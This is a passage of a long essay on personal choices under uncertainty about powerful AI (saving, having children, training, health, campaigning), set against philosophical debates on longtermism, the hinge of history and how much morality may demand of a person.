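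She expects something between the first two. But nobody knows, and she thinks the purpose of saving is to hedge against an uncertain future.

Schrager's argument is least convincing in her second case. A longer life requires more savings only if the things people need still cost money, and Musk denies that they will. She doubts that even the best robot nurse could replace human contact, but someone with free food, housing and medical care might manage without paying for company. She also leaves out the jobless boom, which would be a stronger reason to save than any of her four cases.

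But Musk's conclusion follows only if abundance arrives before people would need their savings, covers what they need, and is shared with them. Even if the nurse gave each of these conditions an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent, the chance of all three would be only 51 percent. Her savings would matter in the other 49 percent of cases, and under the first savings formula she would save about 33 percent of her budget instead of 50 percent.

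The weakest part of the case against saving may be its assumption that AI's gains will be widely shared. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026), Olivia Mitchell, who directs a pensions research centre at the Wharton School, accepts that AI could raise productivity and cut costs, but expects retirement security to keep depending heavily on individual savings. The wealth manager Kristin Pugh notes in the same article that earlier breakthroughs raised productivity without necessarily spreading the gains evenly. Musk himself has called for a "universal high income" through federal cheques as the best answer to unemployment from AI, according to Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026). Congress would have to approve those cheques, so anyone who stops saving now is relying on a law that hasn't passed as well as on the technology.

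The people with the least to fall back on would also lose the most if Musk were wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses. Saving would mean the nurse misses some trips, which will soon be free if Musk is right, but not saving could leave her poor for 20 years if he is wrong.

### Having children

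The rule is harder to apply to having children than to saving money, because the choice makes a large difference in almost every future and much of that difference affects someone else. Mowshowitz tells people who want children to have them. He would rather exist for a while than never exist, and he thinks children make the world better even if it then ends.

Wise agrees that a reasonably happy life cut short is better than no life. She thinks most children are having a pretty good time by about age one, so even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be worthwhile for her own. She asked her older children, who said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Their answer counts against the idea that a short life must wrong the child, though a few children from a happy home can't settle the question.

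A person who thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years might feel that she can't really have a family, because she doesn't expect to be able to raise a child to adulthood. She might also dread being unable to protect the child. One reply is that people kept having children through most of history, even though about half of all children died before adulthood. But those parents hoped that any particular child would survive, and they had few ways to avoid having children. Someone who expects one event to kill all her children together is in a different position, even if each child's chance of growing up is the same.

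Wise's argument also assumes that death is the worst that could happen. One reader of *AI practical advice for the worried* raised futures with suffering on an enormous scale, which could be worse for a child than never having lived. Under the weighting rule, even a small chance of this might matter a lot. Wise admits she hasn't thought it through properly and suggests that undecided people think about it more. Nobody in this exchange offers a good way to estimate how likely such futures are.

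Expectations about AI may also affect when people have children. Someone who expects AI to bring either disaster or a wonderful world could wait and have children only if the wonderful world arrives. Kaufman suggests that such people might either hold off or have children earlier than planned, depending on why they want them. A person who mainly looks forward to grandchildren is counting on a future 50 years away, while one who wants to read to a four-year-old could do so within five years.

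If the nurse waited until 2038, the midpoint of Ord's forecast, she would be 42, which might be too late to have a child unless AI had improved fertility medicine by then. If she had a child at 32, she would probably get at least some early years of family life even if AI came fairly soon. So if she wants a child and isn't persuaded by the fear of something worse than death, uncertainty about AI gives her more reason to have one soon than to wait.

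### School, training and work

Barak wrote his post in response to *turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse* (Mahajan, 2025). Mahajan, a student, describes watching the AI model Claude go from not understanding his homework to solving it easily within a semester. He stopped going to lectures because he couldn't justify the time, and nobody in his class of 300 noticed. In a comment on the essay, a 15-year-old asked whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years, and whether to go to university at all.

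Barak told Mahajan he hoped Mahajan still went to lectures, though he should choose his courses carefully. He warned that students who read very advanced material without learning the foundations and doing the problem sets can feel that they understand it when they don't. That's a good reason to learn properly, but the 15-year-old still doesn't know how long the learning will be useful.

When people train mainly for the money, the payback time matters a lot. Suppose the nurse's two-year course costs $15,000 and then raises her pay by $5,000 a year. She would break even five years from now if her kind of work lasts that long. If she trained as a doctor, breaking even might take well over a decade, and her chance of doing so would depend much more on how soon powerful AI arrives.

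School also has some value to children while they are there. Wise compares today's parents to people in 1750 who raised their children to be good blacksmiths and shoemakers when factories were coming. But factories took a while to replace the old trades, so it would have been premature to stop teaching them in 1750. Her children stay in school partly because the pandemic made her doubt that they would be happier at home, even if school didn't help their careers. The 15-year-old could sit the exams for a similar reason. A few more years of study would be a smaller loss than finding out at 20 that universities still matter and being unable to get into one.

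Choosing specific skills is riskier. In 2023 Mowshowitz advised people to lean towards learning to code. By the end of 2025 a reader had told Barak that he would steer students away from entry-level software jobs, and Barak accepted that some companies seemed to be hiring fewer beginners for work more exposed to AI. Mowshowitz had cautioned that nobody could know when AI would take a given job, and that earlier predictions about which jobs would go now looked wrong. His more general advice to stay flexible and healthy, and to learn to use AI in one's current job, has held up better.

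Wise wouldn't be surprised if childcare became one of the jobs people most wanted a human to do. Nursing has some of the same advantage, so a nursing course may be a better bet than one in accounting. A friend of Wise's thought children shouldn't build their self-image too much around a career, since careers as we know them might disappear. This would still be good advice if the forecast were wrong, unlike a bet on a particular skill.

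### Health and choices that are hard to reverse

Kaufman has trouble with his wrists and other joints. Because medicine might soon improve a lot, he is a bit more willing to live with the trouble instead of having treatment that is unpleasant now and helps later. Waiting makes sense for a sore wrist if it does no lasting harm, but it would be dangerous with a lump or high blood pressure, because better medicine might arrive too late.

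Some spending is also hard to reverse. Kaufman thinks his solar panels may have been a mistake even if they bring a good return, because he could have kept the money invested and decided later what to do with it. If he didn't already own a home, he might prefer to rent. Mowshowitz makes the same point about buying a house and suggests asking how hard it would be to undo. Saving in a US retirement account is easier to undo than it looks. Someone who empties the account early usually pays the tax due and a 10 percent penalty, but Mowshowitz thinks it doesn't take very many years for the tax advantages to outweigh that penalty. So if the nurse pays into her pension and learns in 2032 that she won't need one, she can probably still spend most of the money, whereas she can't get it back if she spends it now and later finds she needs a pension.

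Health also raises a problem for the claim that private choices hardly matter if AI transforms the world, and Kaufman's reasoning doesn't account for it. If powerful AI eventually lets people live for centuries, staying alive until then would matter enormously. Suppose smoking created even a 1 percent chance that the nurse died just before she could have gained 200 years. She would lose two years of life on average, on top of the ordinary damage from smoking.

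This reasoning mostly strengthens health advice she should follow anyway, such as not smoking and going to check-ups. It is more troubling when applied to money. If her wealth at some crucial moment might determine what her life is like for centuries, she could talk herself into working every weekend and never visiting her sister. Even a tiny chance of a large enough prize can outweigh everything else, and she has no reliable way to estimate that chance. Alexander's argument that a little capital would be enough in a hugely rich world gives her some reason not to make those sacrifices.

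### When the uncertainty is the problem

Some younger readers of *You will be OK* thought Barak had missed what worried them. One of them called the uncertainty about AI "the heart of the problem" and contrasted it with growing up in a bad economy, where a young person knows roughly what to expect and can lower her ambitions, make some compromises and try cheap ways to improve her life. With AI she can't rule out either very little automation or almost total automation, and the two call for different preparations. Rich people can prepare for both, but most young people don't have the money. They also can't just trust the experts, because the experts disagree.

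Barak first replied that people raised families even in pre-industrial times, and repeated his view that AI will turn out well or badly for nearly everyone together. The reader explained that the worry was about jobs and money over perhaps 20 years, and Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what people fear, maybe not the most important part. He then offered some hope, saying that if AI takes 20 years or more, its effects might be fairly modest, and that most past technologies did more good than harm. He added that if growth rises well above its usual 2 percent per person, the United States could afford Scandinavian levels of social services, though he wasn't sure its politicians would provide them.

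Another reader answered that new technologies have helped in the long run, but that wages have by some accounts taken up to a hundred years to recover from the disruption, which is too long to help someone who is 20. Barak hoped that voters today would have more influence than English factory workers had in the 1700s, and so wouldn't go through the same thing, but agreed this was uncertain.

A young reader without much money found it hard to take comfort from the prediction of Barak, a Harvard professor with a well-paid job at OpenAI. The reader said it felt like hearing "we will be fine" from someone on a hill while a tsunami approached the beach. Barak acknowledged his material comfort. He replied that nobody has much protection against extinction, but that students face much more uncertainty about jobs than a settled 51-year-old. His wealth doesn't make his prediction wrong, but he and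 the young reader could agree on every probability and still need different plans, because a bad decade for wages would do the reader more harm.

Alexander thinks the middle outcomes are unlikely. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes an ocean of annihilation and a continent of abundance, with only "a tiny shoreline" between them where a few oligarchs take everything. But how much weight the nurse should give an outcome also depends on how much preparation changes it. If the ordinary future has a 50 percent chance and her savings are worth 4 points there, it adds 2 points to the case for saving. A middle outcome with a 5 percent chance adds just as much if her savings are worth 40 points there. The middle outcomes also include more than rule by oligarchs. For example, the nurse might lose her income for ten years before everybody becomes rich.

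The younger readers are right that this makes preparation worthwhile, and Barak is right that constant worry isn't preparation. An emergency fund, low fixed costs, decent health and people who would take her in would help the nurse through a jobless decade, and through an ordinary one too. But saving $200 a month for ten years would give her only $24,000, about seven months of spending if she lives on $40,000 a year. People usually insure against larger losses, but a private insurer would struggle to pay if millions of customers lost their incomes at once. A government could do more by taxing those who had gained from AI, but the nurse can't arrange that on her own.

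## The case that effort counts most before powerful AI arrives

Before the hand-off, people may have to settle matters such as the rules for sharing AI's gains, because they might not get the chance afterwards. Legacy Branch also expects the important choices to come soon, and concludes that most people should relax. But someone could accept the same forecast and conclude that an evening's work is worth more now than it will ever be again, because by 2050 the same work might change nothing.

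Effort counts most before powerful AI arrives only if the work can't wait until afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't always leave the problems AI creates for AI to solve, even though AI that does almost everything better than people should also be better at solving them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, MacAskill imagined a century of new technology arriving in ten years. If that had happened from 1925, three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day, but leaders wouldn't have thought any faster. Robert Kennedy, who helped handle the real crisis, said that with 24 hours instead of 13 days, he and his colleagues would probably have taken much riskier actions.

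AI advisers could help, though MacAskill expects governments to adopt them much more slowly than companies will. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) also points out that whoever builds a superintelligence must decide beforehand whom or what it should obey. They can't ask the superintelligence, because its answer would depend on how they had built it.

### Improving the futures in which people survive

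In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that survival is only part of what people can improve. Legacy Branch's park ranger and zookeeper both keep people alive, so someone who cared only about preventing extinction would have no reason to prefer the ranger.

MacAskill splits the value of the future into two parts. "Surviving", *S*, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction. "Flourishing", *F*, is how good the future would be on average if people avoid that, as a share of the best future they could feasibly reach. The expected value is then

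$$EV = S \times F$$

He thinks *S* is above 80 percent and *F* below 10 percent. At exactly 80 and 10, the future is worth 8 percent of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Nobody could do either completely, but raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

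This result depends more on the 10 percent estimate for *F* than on the 80 percent estimate for survival. Someone who thought survival only 20 percent likely, but agreed about *F*, would still find 2.25 times as much room for improvement in *F* as in survival. If she kept her survival estimate but thought a surviving humanity would get 80 percent of the way to the best future, she would find 16 times as much room for improvement in survival as in *F*.

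MacAskill expects a low *F* because he thinks the best futures are a narrow target and later generations probably won't home in on it. He thinks the best feasible future could be far better than the utopia many people would describe, a society like ours without its obvious flaws. Moving from today's world to that utopia could look like a tiny step by comparison. The nurse might be delighted with free medicine, a long life and no need to work. But if her comfort depended on billions of digital minds that could suffer and had no rights, her world could be very far from the best one. Anyone who thinks a comfortable life for everybody is close to the best possible will choose a much higher *F*, which removes most of the argument.

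He also thinks *F* gets too little attention, because nearly everyone has a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe in their own lifetime, but hardly anyone has one to care how good life is in 2500.

He acknowledges that the argument's weak point is whether anyone knows how to improve *F*. On his figures, one extra point of *F* is worth eight times as much as one extra point of *S*, so survival should come first if a point of *F* takes more than eight times as much effort to gain as a point of *S*. He isn't confident which is the higher priority and claims only that the two are roughly comparable.

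Many of his practical proposals are meant to keep options open, because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He wants society to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state from which it could work out where to go next. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, and the countries that set up Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with an interim agreement and negotiated a permanent one later. Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers to make a coup harder. A lawyer working on a space treaty might, perhaps without much opposition, add a clause requiring international consent before anyone claims resources outside the solar system.

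Hanson would expect most such efforts to have no lasting effect. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. Even if MacAskill is right that history will settle in this way, people's efforts could still make the outcome worse. Helping democracies stay ahead in AI might prevent a dictatorship from dominating the world, or it might speed up an arms race. MacAskill expects many of the ideas on his list to turn out misguided or even harmful.

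### Whether this is an unusually influential time

Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that people alive now are probably not at the hinge. He measured a time's influence by how much expected good someone can do by spending a given amount then, rather than investing it. He wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or leave it to successors. At a 5 percent real return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now does more good than investing only if today's opportunities are extraordinary.

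His first argument starts from prior probability, which is how likely a claim is before considering the evidence for it. Someone who knows nothing about her place in history should reason as if she had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, her chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, it is one in a hundred million.

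Only very strong evidence can overcome a low prior. To move from one in a hundred million to one in ten, someone would need evidence about 10 million times more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard for statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and scientists call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill thought the informal arguments about AI and extinction couldn't come close to a factor of 10 million.

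He also found the claim fishy. If someone deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, a person who concludes that she lives at the most important moment ever has probably made a mistake, perhaps because events around her are more vivid than events in 1400 or 2900. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the neighbouring states, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

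His second argument was that influence has grown over time. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had terrible moral views by our standards. Such a person would have done more good by passing their money down to us than by spending it on their own ideas. People in 2300 will presumably know much more than we do, so perhaps we should pass our money on to them.

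MacAskill took seriously two pieces of evidence on the other side. First, everybody still lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach them all and one person can contact almost anyone else instantly. Second, the economy is growing too fast to last. Even at 2 percent a year, after 10,000 years it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Humanity must therefore be in an unusually fast period of invention, when it is more likely to come across the few technologies that matter most. He thought this was a good reason to expect the most influential people to live within the next few thousand years, but not much reason to think they are alive today.

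In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replied that MacAskill tested a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will settle other star systems. If people knew that, they would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. But Parfit thought this period was decisive because humanity might not survive it.

Allowing for extinction changes the prior enormously. Let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If *N* is uncertain, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* across the possibilities, which can be far higher than 1 divided by the average *N*. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. Then

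$$E\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) \ge 0.1 \times \frac{1}{7700} = \frac{1}{77000}$$

which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. Evidence would now have to be only about 8,600 times more likely if the claim is true, instead of many trillions of times, to bring it up to one in ten.

Mogensen's arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the added probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out now. In those futures, we would have few rivals for influence because nobody would come after us. The prior probability of a turning point followed by a long and glorious future stays about as low as MacAskill said. So Mogensen's correction strengthens the case for preventing extinction more than the case for improving *F*.

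They also disagree about the trend. Mogensen points out that the choice between spending and investing depends on the difference in how much good each can do. If the good people can do by spending has risen since 1600, but the good they can do by investing has risen just as much, the trend gives no reason to wait. He also finds the distinction unclear, because MacAskill counts time spent recruiting new altruists as investing but seems to count other ways of changing a society's values as spending. Mogensen argues only that MacAskill failed to show that this isn't the hinge of history, and doesn't try to show that it is.

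By 2025 MacAskill had largely changed his mind, for reasons unrelated to Mogensen's. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing people who extrapolate broad historical trends with people who reason about how a particular technology works, and that the second group had done better on Covid, solar power and AI. He also said the evidence about AI was much stronger than in the late 2010s. Investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expected unusually rapid progress over the next five to ten years.

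The last reason seems the best of the three. MacAskill kept no formal score of the forecasts, and he admits that superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events, mostly don't share his new views. Even if the point about investment is right, someone in the next million years could have more influence, but the nurse only needs to know whether she could do more good by waiting. If powerful AI arrives in 2038, the midpoint of Ord's forecast, money she invests now at 5 percent will have grown only 1.8-fold by then, and she may have no way to pass it on to altruists living centuries later. Even if MacAskill's 2020 view had been right, it would have been a reason for her to save for future campaigns rather than spend the money on herself.

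### What she gets out of it herself

Even someone who doesn't care about distant generations has a reason to want to prevent a catastrophe, because it might kill her, her sister and any child she has.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that danger from Ord's published figures. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. Together these make about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying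 in a car accident. The constant rate is a simplification, and they accept that the worst of the danger from AI may come after those ten years.

They then apply the test that US agencies use for road safety. They expect a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, and discounting heavily for the delay, they put the benefit at $646 billion. Americans alive today would gain about 80 percent of the years of life saved, so the programme would be worth its cost even if nobody cared about anyone born later.

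The 0.1-point cut is a judgement, though Shulman and Thornley consider it cautious and think 0.5 points more likely. On their most conservative assumptions, the programme would fail the test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list, about $300 billion would go on preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance, so the total shows little about how well money spent on AI would work.

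In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 percent of output annually. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile even if future generations are given no value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure of at least 10 percent of consumption a year, even using the AI scientist Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. But that calculation assumes the money would remove the danger completely, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones's 5 percent also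 depends on how well the spending works.

So a selfish voter has good reason to want her government to spend more on safety, but much less reason to work for it herself. Shulman and Thornley say that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest", because a campaigner gives her own time or money and shares the benefits with everybody. On their cautious figures, the programme would cost each American about $1,200 and give each about $2,000 worth of safety. If the nurse alone gave $1,200 to such a programme, and each dollar did equal good, she would produce about $2,000 worth of safety for Americans as a whole, but her own share would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent.

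They rely on altruists to solve this problem. People willing to make sacrifices for others can get the subject onto the political agenda, and then everyone pays a share through taxes. That gives the nurse a reason to hope other people join in, but she needs some concern for others to start campaigning.

### A decisive time for humanity, but perhaps not for her

Perhaps a few thousand people will set the terms of the hand-off, and the nurse isn't one of them. MacAskill himself raised this problem in his essay on the hinge of history, where he says that a farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities that make a time influential, so for him it doesn't matter how influential the time is. Even if this were the last generation, the million most influential people would be only one in every 7,700 people.

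MacAskill responds by asking who can use resources best, as well as when to use them. That gives the nurse a reason to donate to people who already work on AI rules, since they may be better placed to use her money than anyone she could fund in 2060. This advice helps people with money to spare, which the farmer may not have.

Early work by a few people can also matter more than it appears to at the time. In 2012 and 2013 MacAskill attended seminars on a book Bostrom was still writing, *Superintelligence*. He found them frustrating and thought they would have little impact, but he now considers the book enormously influential in the debate about AI. This is some evidence that philosophers at Oxford can have such influence, though many other seminars at the time presumably had little effect. It is weaker evidence about what people outside the field could do in their spare time, such as a nurse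 with two free evenings.

She also has to know which changes would help. MacAskill doesn't count someone as influential if she could change history but has no way of knowing how, and his list may include harmful ideas. She could reduce this problem by supporting measures that look good for several reasons, such as better pandemic detection, which would be useful even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

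Timing affects which kind of effort makes sense. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs arrives by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. If the nurse spent until 2034 retraining for AI policy, there would be an even chance that such AI would arrive before she finished, and a one in four chance that she would have more than a decade to use her training. A donation this year has time to do some good in nearly all of those cases, so she might give a little now before deciding whether to change careers.

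### Alexander's washcloth

Alexander's January 2026 essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, asks much less of people. He writes for well-off readers in Silicon Valley who fear that the next few years are their last chance to get rich. If so, he argues, these years are also their last chance to change the world, because anyone who could change the world could get paid to do it, or to stop. He thinks they will be fine even if they don't get rich. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so Alexander's worst case is that they end up owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

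Alexander wants people to stop competing for wealth and contribute something. His example is St Veronica, who gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion. Millions of people still honour her, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. He expects that if humanity fills the galaxies, historians will study our generation almost person by person, so even a small kindness might earn lasting fame. He suggests making art, giving to a cause, discovering something interesting or making a prediction.

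However, people can be remembered without making a difference. Veronica's cloth didn't prevent the crucifixion, and she may not have existed, since the story isn't in the Gospels. Alexander imagines a heroine who gets 0.000038501 percent of the credit for a happy future, which is about 3,000 times an equal share among 7.7 billion people. A nurse who doubts that she can affect AI at all has no particular reason to expect so much. But she can learn from the essay that a contribution needn't be decisive to be worth making, which is how most people already think about helping a neighbour.

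Alexander also counts having fun as a good use of these years. He says history remembers Epicurus for his circle of friends and a Mesopotamian merchant for his terrible copper. His advice overlaps with Legacy Branch's, but he thinks people should enjoy this period because it is extraordinary, while Legacy Branch's reason is that they can't control it. He would approve of both the nurse's choir practice and her campaign, and would object if she gave them up to work extra shifts in the hope of being richer after powerful AI arrives. But he was writing for people who are already comfortable, and his objection doesn't apply to a nurse who takes an extra shift to build up an emergency fund.

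## Whether people may put their own lives first even if they could help

Suppose the nurse concludes that she could use her evenings to improve how the arrival of powerful AI turns out. She might still want to go to choir. Legacy Branch's defence no longer applies to her, because it relied on her having no leverage. She needs a reason to think that someone who could help is sometimes allowed not to. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years, mostly in relation to famine and poverty.

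### Singer's pond

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) argues for a demanding duty to help others. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, Singer says, they ought to. He was writing when nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. He imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, and says he ought to wade in because muddying his clothes hardly matters next to a child's death. In his view, the duty is the same however far away the victim is, and however many other people could help and don't.

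The pond is an easy case partly because the rescue happens only once. Refugees still need help after the first donation, and on Singer's principle the nurse should keep giving until another gift would cause her and her family as much suffering as it relieved. By then she would be nearly as poor as a refugee. Singer also accepts that, with the world as it is, people ought to work full time at relieving great suffering, with enough rest to stay effective, so she could keep the choir only if it made her better at helping.

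Singer also offers a weaker principle, on which people must help only if they lose nothing morally significant. This would let her keep the choir if singing matters morally, but probably not buy a coat just to look fashionable. He later decided that this version is too easy to avoid, since a person could sincerely believe that being well dressed matters. The philosopher John Arthur, who had pointed this out, also thought that people may give extra weight to their own interests because those interests are their own. Singer thinks this conflicts with the impartiality of moral judgement. He agrees that things usually go better if each person mainly runs her own life, but he treats this as a rule of thumb that mass starvation overrides.

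Hardly anyone lives as Singer recommends. He doesn't count this against his principle, because people are partly selfish and he would expect them to fall short of even a correct principle.

### From what is best to what one ought to do

The stakes get much larger if future people count as well as refugees. The strong longtermism of Greaves and MacAskill has two forms. The axiological form holds that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The deontic form holds that people ought to choose such options. Someone could accept the first and reject the second. The nurse, for example, might agree that the world would be better if she campaigned but deny that she has a duty to.

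Greaves and MacAskill argue that a person ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, she can do so without breaking any serious moral rule, and she would give up comparatively little. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some permissions might hold however high the stakes, such as the permission to save one's own child. But they think that choosing a career or a charity for the sake of the far future usually requires much smaller sacrifices.

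They are most confident about where people should send money they have already decided to give away, and less sure how much people should give. They leave that question to the existing debate about how demanding morality is, adding only that if there is a fixed limit to what morality can require, most people in rich countries are far from reaching it. So their argument bears more on where the nurse should send her $200 than on whether she has to send it.

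It also depends on what counts as minor. Missing one rehearsal is minor, but if she has two free evenings a week and gives up every one because each is a small loss, she loses 1,040 evenings in ten years, which is most of her private life. Greaves and MacAskill would need to say whether she should judge the evenings one at a time or all together.

Other critics dispute whether the value of an act can make it a duty. On a non-aggregative view, tiny benefits to a huge number of people can't add up to outweigh one person's serious claim. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have brought only a tiny expected benefit to any particular person, but might still have had a duty to fight. They concede that nobody in their examples has to pass up a chance to save many identified people. Heikkinen argues that they haven't shown non-aggregative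 views to be clearly mistaken. Such views would help the nurse, though, only if giving up choir were a serious loss to her.

The other dispute is about whether future people could complain if she stayed at choir. Policies that change the long-term future also change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. People in a worse future would mostly not have existed in the better one, so she hasn't made them worse off. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, thinks this "non-identity problem" gives plausible grounds for denying that people always have a duty to do what is best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill answer that most of the expected damage from climate change will also fall on people not yet born, and governments plainly ought to act on it. That is a good reason to think people owe something to the unborn, but a much weaker reason to think this duty grows with their number until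 it takes up all her evenings.

### Projects that give a reason to live

Bernard Williams distrusted weighing a person's life against the total good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he wanted to know how people could think about morality without becoming alienated from their deepest values and projects. His essay *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976) discusses "ground projects", the commitments that give someone a reason to go on living. These needn't be selfish, and might include caring for one's family or ending malaria.

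If the nurse had to drop such a project whenever she could do more good without it, she could lose her reason for caring what happens next. Williams thought it unreasonable to expect that of anyone, so he would let her keep the project. This covers her closest relationships and perhaps her music. It doesn't cover most of what people spend money on, since few of those things give them a reason to live. Williams also admitted that a ground project can conflict radically with morality. A gangster may live for his gang, for example, but that doesn't excuse what he does for it.

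The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford replied to Williams that the trouble lies in the state of the world. Extreme poverty is a constant emergency, and emergencies disrupt people's projects. Without it, she argued, impartial morality would leave people free to live as they liked. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, tests this with a simple economic model in which everyone in a generation is equally rich, so nobody is in an emergency. Each generation divides its wealth between spending and saving, and wants the greatest total well-being across all generations. The best share of output to save is roughly

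$$s^*=\frac{r-\delta}{\eta r}$$

where *r* is the return on savings, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *η* measures how fast extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With a return of 4 percent, an extinction risk of 0.1 percent and *η* = 1, people should save 97.5 percent of everything they produce.

The figure is far too high for a real economy, partly because the model leaves out productivity growth that happens without any saving. An estimate from a more realistic model was still as high as 50 percent. So Ashford may be right about poverty, but ending it wouldn't free the nurse from demands on behalf of later generations.

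### Wolf's moral saints

It might be a mistake to want a life wholly devoted to morality, even if such a life were possible. Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, describes a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. He spends his time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam rather than reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. He also has to be "very, very nice", and can't really enjoy a cynical joke. Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like this.

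A saint could play the oboe if that did the most good, perhaps because it stopped him from burning out. But he'd have to be ready to give it up as soon as it stopped being useful. Wolf thinks this is a weak and peculiar way to love something. People who grow roses usually do it because roses are beautiful, and Wolf borrows Williams's phrase "one thought too many" to describe someone who also needs to check that they add to the general happiness.

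Wolf concludes that people can judge a life from a second point of view, by asking what sort of person it would be good to be. From that point of view, the nurse's singing counts in her favour even if it does little for anyone else. Wolf doesn't like to say that the singing is morally permitted, because she doesn't think people need moral permission to live as they do.

Wolf leaves ordinary duties unchanged, so the nurse must still pull the child out of the pond. She also grants that Mother Teresa was morally better than Katharine Hepburn, and that the happiness a saint gives up is "pathetically small" compared with the good he could do. She defends interests that are worth having rather than pleasure as such, so her argument supports choir better than an evening of television the nurse doesn't much like. The nurse also wants to know how many evenings she may keep for herself, but Wolf doubts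 that any theory could settle that.

Adams (1984) argues in *Saints* that real saints don't look much like Wolf's. Francis of Assisi was eccentric and joyful, and Gandhi was so truthful that he offended people. Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his mission in Africa and played it even before he knew that this would help him raise money. Adams thinks Wolf mistakenly assumes that a morally excellent person must make every action as good as possible, so that even a nap would count against her. He says the saints had time for things that didn't have to be done because they trusted God to meet the needs they couldn't.

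Adams's defense of saints leaves Wolf's conclusion mostly intact, since he agrees that people shouldn't give morality their maximal devotion, which he thinks only God deserves. A nurse who isn't religious lacks the saints' trust that someone else will meet the remaining need, but she can still accept that a good person doesn't have to justify how she spends every hour.

### How much extra weight a person may give herself

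Samuel Scheffler came closest to answering the question about the number of evenings. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) he proposed the moral prerogative, which gives a person's own projects extra weight. Mogensen writes the simplest version as a sum. A person must do something only if it gives the highest value of

$$u_{\text{own}}+\frac{1}{k}\,u_{\text{others}}$$

where the two terms are her own well-being and everyone else's added together, and *k* is some number above 1. Suppose *k* is 100 and giving up choir would cost the nurse 5 points of well-being. She may keep singing unless her evenings would bring other people more than 500 points. She's also free to give up choir for less than that, because the prerogative allows people to favour themselves without requiring them to.

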